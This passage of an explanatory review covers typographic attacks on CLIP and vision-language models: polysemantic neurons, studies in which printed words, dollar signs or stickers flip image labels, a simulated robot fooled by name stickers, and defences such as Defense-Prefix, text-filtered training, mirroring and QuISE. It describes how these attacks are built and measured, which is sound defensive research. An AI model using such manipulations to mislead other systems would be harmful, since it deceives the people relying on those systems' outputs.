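Goh and colleagues could interpret about three quarters of the CLIP neurons they sampled in 2021, but 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. Some of these things seemed suspiciously linked. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, as if its response had started with the letters these names share and spread from there.

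Polysemantic neurons are the main argument for sparse autoencoders. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons, so researchers must separate the concepts to study them. A sparse autoencoder is trained to do this by representing the network's activations with a few active features from a large set. OpenAI's failure to find a San Francisco neuron also supports this approach, and the company suggested that CLIP might store the city as a direction across many neurons. Hufe and colleagues list one study that applies sparse autoencoders to typographic attacks, in which Joseph and colleagues (2025) steer CLIP's vision transformer by adjusting the autoencoder features.

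In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who co-authored the 2021 paper on CLIP's multimodal neurons and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He traces the idea to a subsection of the 2021 paper. The finance neuron would fit this description well, since piggy banks, prices and dollar signs all relate to one subject.

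Cammarata's numbers come mostly from language models. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He cautions that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 open language models. To keep their predictions almost unchanged, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A full explanation of one answer may therefore involve a great many neurons,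 even if each one is easy to interpret.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined both what activates a language model's neurons and what they add to its output. One neuron responds to two unrelated kinds of prompt, about who wrote a Gospel and about the password cracker John the Ripper, and adds "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In Part 2 (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

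Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see when a model would get a fact wrong. They usually had to switch off many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. If CLIP connects dollar signs with piggy banks in a similar way, ablating unit 1330 alone would leave many of the errors, so a good version of the missing test would also ablate money-related neurons in groups of increasing size.

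## Measuring and reducing the weakness, 2021 to 2026

### What kind of error is it?

OpenAI presented the mislabelled apple and poodle as the results of an attack. Within days, Stanislav Fort questioned that term in *Pixels still beat text*. He wrote class names on paper by hand and pasted images of them, as stickers, onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. CLIP classified 87.37% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly without stickers, and all of them when each had a sticker naming its correct class.

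A sticker can therefore correct CLIP as well as mislead it. CLIP classified one picture of a frog as a bird until Fort added a sticker with the word "frog". He concluded that a sticker "should not be viewed as a traditional adversarial attack", meaning small, calculated changes to an image's pixels. Such changes also worked on CLIP and could override the stickers. In one example, CLIP classified a bird with a "deer" sticker as a deer, but after pixel changes it classified the same picture as an automobile with 98% confidence. When Fort confined the changes to the sticker, they often failed to change the classification.

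A related objection is that CLIP may not be making a mistake. The word is in the picture, and a list of class names doesn't specify whether to name the object or the writing. Someone who wants to sort photographs by object still gets a wrong answer. But if ambiguity is the whole explanation, captions that clearly ask for the object should remove the errors.

In *Language-biased image classification* (2022), Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues printed red words across the middle of photographs and counted how often the words changed CLIP's label. In these results, both the added words and the answer options were specific names such as "dog".

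| Caption | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| a photo of a X | 73.97% |
| a red word label over a picture of a X | 66.23% |
| a longer caption, for a photo of red writing over a picture of a X | 62.69% |
| a text that says X | 88.22% |
| the longer caption, with the printed word included | 34.92% |

Captions that specified the object reduced the error rate a little, and captions that also named the misleading word cut it by about half. So ambiguity explains some of the errors, but the label still changed in about a third of cases when one of the captions could accurately describe the whole picture. The most effective caption is also hard to use as a defence, because the user has to know the misleading word.

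### Words that don't name a class

Noever and Noever described CLIP as tending to "read first, look later". Some later papers, such as Iranmanesh and Liu's *Not What You Asked For* (2026), credit the phrase to Goh and colleagues.

Noever and Noever also found that misspelled labels still misled CLIP about a golf ball, but changing "Granny" to "Grannie" in another label made it classify the object instead of the text. In at least one case, black letters changed the answer and red ones did not.

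In another test, CLIP labeled a sign reading "hungry, need help" as a "piggy bank" when dollar signs were placed over it, so the symbol overrode other writing as well as a photograph. CLIP also classified a drawing of the caduceus, a staff with two snakes, as a stethoscope, while an ordinary image classifier labeled it a hook. The rod of Asclepius, which has a better historical claim to represent medicine, did not have this effect. These are single pictures, but they suggest that CLIP associates symbols with objects in areas other than money, and that these associations depend on how people use the symbols online.

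Lemesle and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale. They added each of 150 words, 12 of them broad category names and 138 specific ones, to each of 274 pictures, making 41,100 test images. When the added word was broad and CLIP had to choose among specific names, its label changed in 41.24% of cases. When the word was specific and the options were broad, the label changed in 28.29%. The added word was not an option in either case, though some of the new labels were related to it. When the word was an option, the rates were 73.97% for specific names and 92.77% for broad ones. These figures count every change of label, so they are not directly comparable with the 2021 success rates, which count only changes to the attacker's target.

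Lemesle and colleagues also compared CLIP with people, who are slower to categorise a picture when the word printed on it is related in meaning to what it shows. To look for the same pattern in CLIP, they used a separate language model to measure how similar each added word was to CLIP's original label, and found about the same similarity whether or not the label changed. In another test, they added "animal" to 156 pictures and then "person" to the same pictures. Both words made the pictures' embeddings more alike, but neither had a distinct effect on pictures of its own category. The researchers concluded that CLIP's image encoder represents written words separately from the things they name.

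This finding and the earlier evidence for multimodal neurons can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Lemesle and colleagues mostly examined the encoder's final output, and two embeddings can differ greatly overall even if a few neurons respond to both the word and the object. If dollar signs activate a money neuron, they should raise the score for "piggy bank" whatever else is in the picture. That would fit the 2021 examples, in which the same symbol worked on very different pictures.

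### Early defences and what they cost

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers proposed several ways to make CLIP less sensitive to text in images. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), Azuma and Matsui compared their method with two earlier ones.

Materzyńska and colleagues (2022) tried to separate written from visual concepts. They trained a linear transformation, a fixed table of multiplications, that takes CLIP's embeddings and keeps the visual content while removing the spelling. PAINT (2022) changes the image encoder itself. Its developers train a copy of the encoder on pictures with misleading text and then mix the old and new weights:

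patched weights = (1 − α) · original + α · retrained

A small α keeps the model close to the original, so it loses less of its general ability. Azuma and Matsui used 0.35.

The Defense-Prefix method leaves CLIP unchanged and adds an artificial word before each class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". This word is a single list of numbers, trained with two losses. The first penalises wrong answers on pictures with misleading text. The second, which counts three times as much, penalises any difference between CLIP's answers on clean pictures with and without the prefix. Without the second loss, average accuracy on clean pictures fell to 55.43%.

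These are the average accuracies in their comparison:

| Method | Clean pictures | Text added by computer | Photographs of real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |
| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |

Separating the concepts lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 12 points, while PAINT lowered it by about 2 and Defense-Prefix by 0.64. The first two columns use the same ten collections of pictures, and comparing them shows that even with the best defence, accuracy under attack was almost 12 points below that of unchanged CLIP on clean pictures. Defense-Prefix's gain of 17.70 points on real labels is an average over three test sets of very different sizes. It gained 10.8 points on RTA-100, which has 1,000 of the 1,281 pictures, and weighting every picture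 equally would give a gain of about 13 points.

Azuma and Matsui also tested an object detector built on RN50x4, the model with the finance neuron. When the researchers supplied the objects' locations, misleading text lowered the detector's score from 65.5 to 25.0 on a standard scale from 0 to 100. The prefix raised it to 41.0.

A more drastic approach is to keep text out of the training images. Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple found text in about 40% of their 1.1 billion training images (*Less is More*, 2023). They trained one CLIP-type model on the full dataset and another, for the same number of steps, on the 0.7 billion pairs whose images had no text. To test the models, they printed the name of an easily confused class on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

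Discarding training pictures that contained text raised accuracy on the attacked pictures from 35.73% to 68.78% and on the clean versions from 68.66% to 70.77%. Training on a random sample of 0.7 billion pairs did not produce these gains, so the improvement came from removing text rather than from having fewer pictures. Blurring the text instead raised accuracy on the attacked pictures to only 45.78%.

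Cao and colleagues' filter would probably take away CLIP's ability to read, a task they think a separate program should handle. The filter would also discard many pictures of price tags and shop signs, removing much of the material from which CLIP could learn to connect dollar signs with money. It might therefore weaken the dollar-sign attack too, but they tested it only against attacks that used class names.

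In *CLIP in Mirror* (2024), Wang, Yang and colleagues presented a defence that needs no training. It puts each picture through CLIP twice, once normally and once flipped left to right, which doubles the encoding work. Flipping makes most words unreadable but leaves objects such as dogs recognisable. The average similarity between the two embeddings was 0.985 for clean pictures and 0.823 for pictures with added text. The method builds a new embedding from the flipped version, plus those numbers in the original whose sign stays the same after flipping. It beat Defense-Prefix by 4.17 points on real labels and 5.89 on computer-added text. Dollar signs could be difficult for it, because people can easily recognise a mirrored "$" and CLIP may be able to as well.

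### Handwritten notes and a household robot

The photographs in the early test sets covered at most 100 kinds of object. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in April 2025, contains 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object. Nine people placed sticky notes beside the objects and wrote one of 206 unrelated words or phrases on each note. The researchers also made two other versions of each photograph, a clean one with the writing covered in the note's colour and one with the same text in a computer font.

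Researchers tested 99 CLIP-type models, which had to choose between an object's name and the word on a note. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the word was handwritten and 36 when it was in a computer font. OpenAI's original models did much worse than average. RN50's accuracy fell from 97.76% to 36.61% with handwriting, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Convolutional models were more vulnerable on average than OpenAI's vision transformers, and larger notes reduced accuracy more.

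Training data made a large difference between models of the same design. One model trained on an unfiltered collection scored 88.72% on the handwritten notes. Another, trained on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches from that collection, scored 71.15%. This supports the earlier suspicion about LAION-2B that filtering with CLIP favours captions that repeat words in the picture.

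Westerhoff and colleagues also gave the photographs to vision-language models, which had to pick one of two answers. The LLaVA models they tested all use the same OpenAI image encoder. The encoder alone scored 33.85% on the handwritten notes, while a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.43% and one with 34 billion scored 84.85%. A larger language model apparently makes better use of the encoder's output, perhaps because it is better at telling a label from an object.

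But larger models did not always do better. Google's Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did worse than the largest LLaVA. GPT-4o did best, losing about 3 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 4, which lost about 8. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. Iranmanesh and Liu tested a simulated household robot that was supposed to fetch an object. They put stickers with the object's name along the robot's expected route. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%), and in 37 of those 40 it picked up a sticker. Because the software stored each label in a map of the room, a single misreading could send the robot back to a sticker that was no longer in view.

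The experiment shows how such an error can spread through a robot's software, but it is weak evidence of how often real robots would fail. The robot's original object detector was not vulnerable to text, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to imitate other designs. Even without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks and reached the final step in another 49. The test used only those 59 tasks.

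### Changing the text in the picture

Most of the defences above need access to a model's internals or its list of class names, which users of commercial vision-language models usually don't have. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, August 2026) instead edits the picture before the model answers.

Researchers first tested what makes the added text harmful, using 600 pictures and two models. Average accuracy was 88.92% on the clean pictures and 57.08% under attack. Blurring, rotating or otherwise altering the text's appearance raised accuracy under attack to 64.64%, while removing or changing its meaning raised it to 86.57%. Further tests showed that replacement words did the least harm when they were unrelated to the question.

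QuISE first has the model read the text in the picture and select any that might affect its answer. It then makes two copies of the picture and replaces the selected text with irrelevant words, using different words in each copy. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer for the original picture.

QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by the attacks across four models, each tested on 8,558 attacked pictures. It also changed 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that were right despite an attack to wrong ones. Its main drawback, which that rate doesn't include, is worse performance when the user's question is about the text. On clean pictures with such questions, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its normal performance. Deleting the selected text defended slightly better against the attacks, but preserved 37 to 42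 percentage points less of the models' performance on reading tasks.

The results also show that a model can answer almost every SCAM question correctly and still be easy to mislead with better-chosen words. Without any defence, GPT-4.1-mini answered 99.1% of the questions about SCAM's handwritten notes correctly, but it scored 54.8% on another benchmark, in which a vision-language model had composed misleading text to suit each picture. QuISE raised the second score to 76.7%.

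### Tests with symbols and associated words

Many of these benchmarks use only text that names a possible answer. In SCAM, the model chooses between the object's name and the word on the note. Cao and colleagues printed ImageNet class names. Neither test measures whether a dollar sign makes a model answer "piggy bank".

*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* studies an attack closer to the dollar-sign one. The researchers collected 87,000 logos, symbols and pieces of text from a public set of captioned images and discarded any text that matched a class name. For each target class, they pasted the items onto a few pictures from other classes, kept the items that most often made the model choose the target, and tested those on new pictures. To make sure the items weren't working just by hiding the object, they counted only pictures that the model still classified correctly when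 a blank patch covered the same area.

Individual texts and graphics succeeded up to 90% of the time, and combinations of the two succeeded up to 100%. Text was the most effective, followed by graphics containing text and then graphics without any. "Retirement" made models classify people as seniors, an association similar to the one between dollar signs and a piggy bank, and "katsu" worked for Japan. Many of the other successful texts were misspellings such as "senors", which require much less abstraction. The wordless graphics for Japan included red-and-white designs similar to its flag.

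These rates are what an attacker can achieve after a long search, so they don't indicate how well an arbitrary symbol would work. Some of the tasks also had only two classes, which makes it easier to get the model to choose the target class than with ImageNet's 1,000. As a defence, the researchers described the added item in the caption or asked the model to describe it before answering. This lowered success rates by up to 15%, with the smallest reduction for graphics without text.
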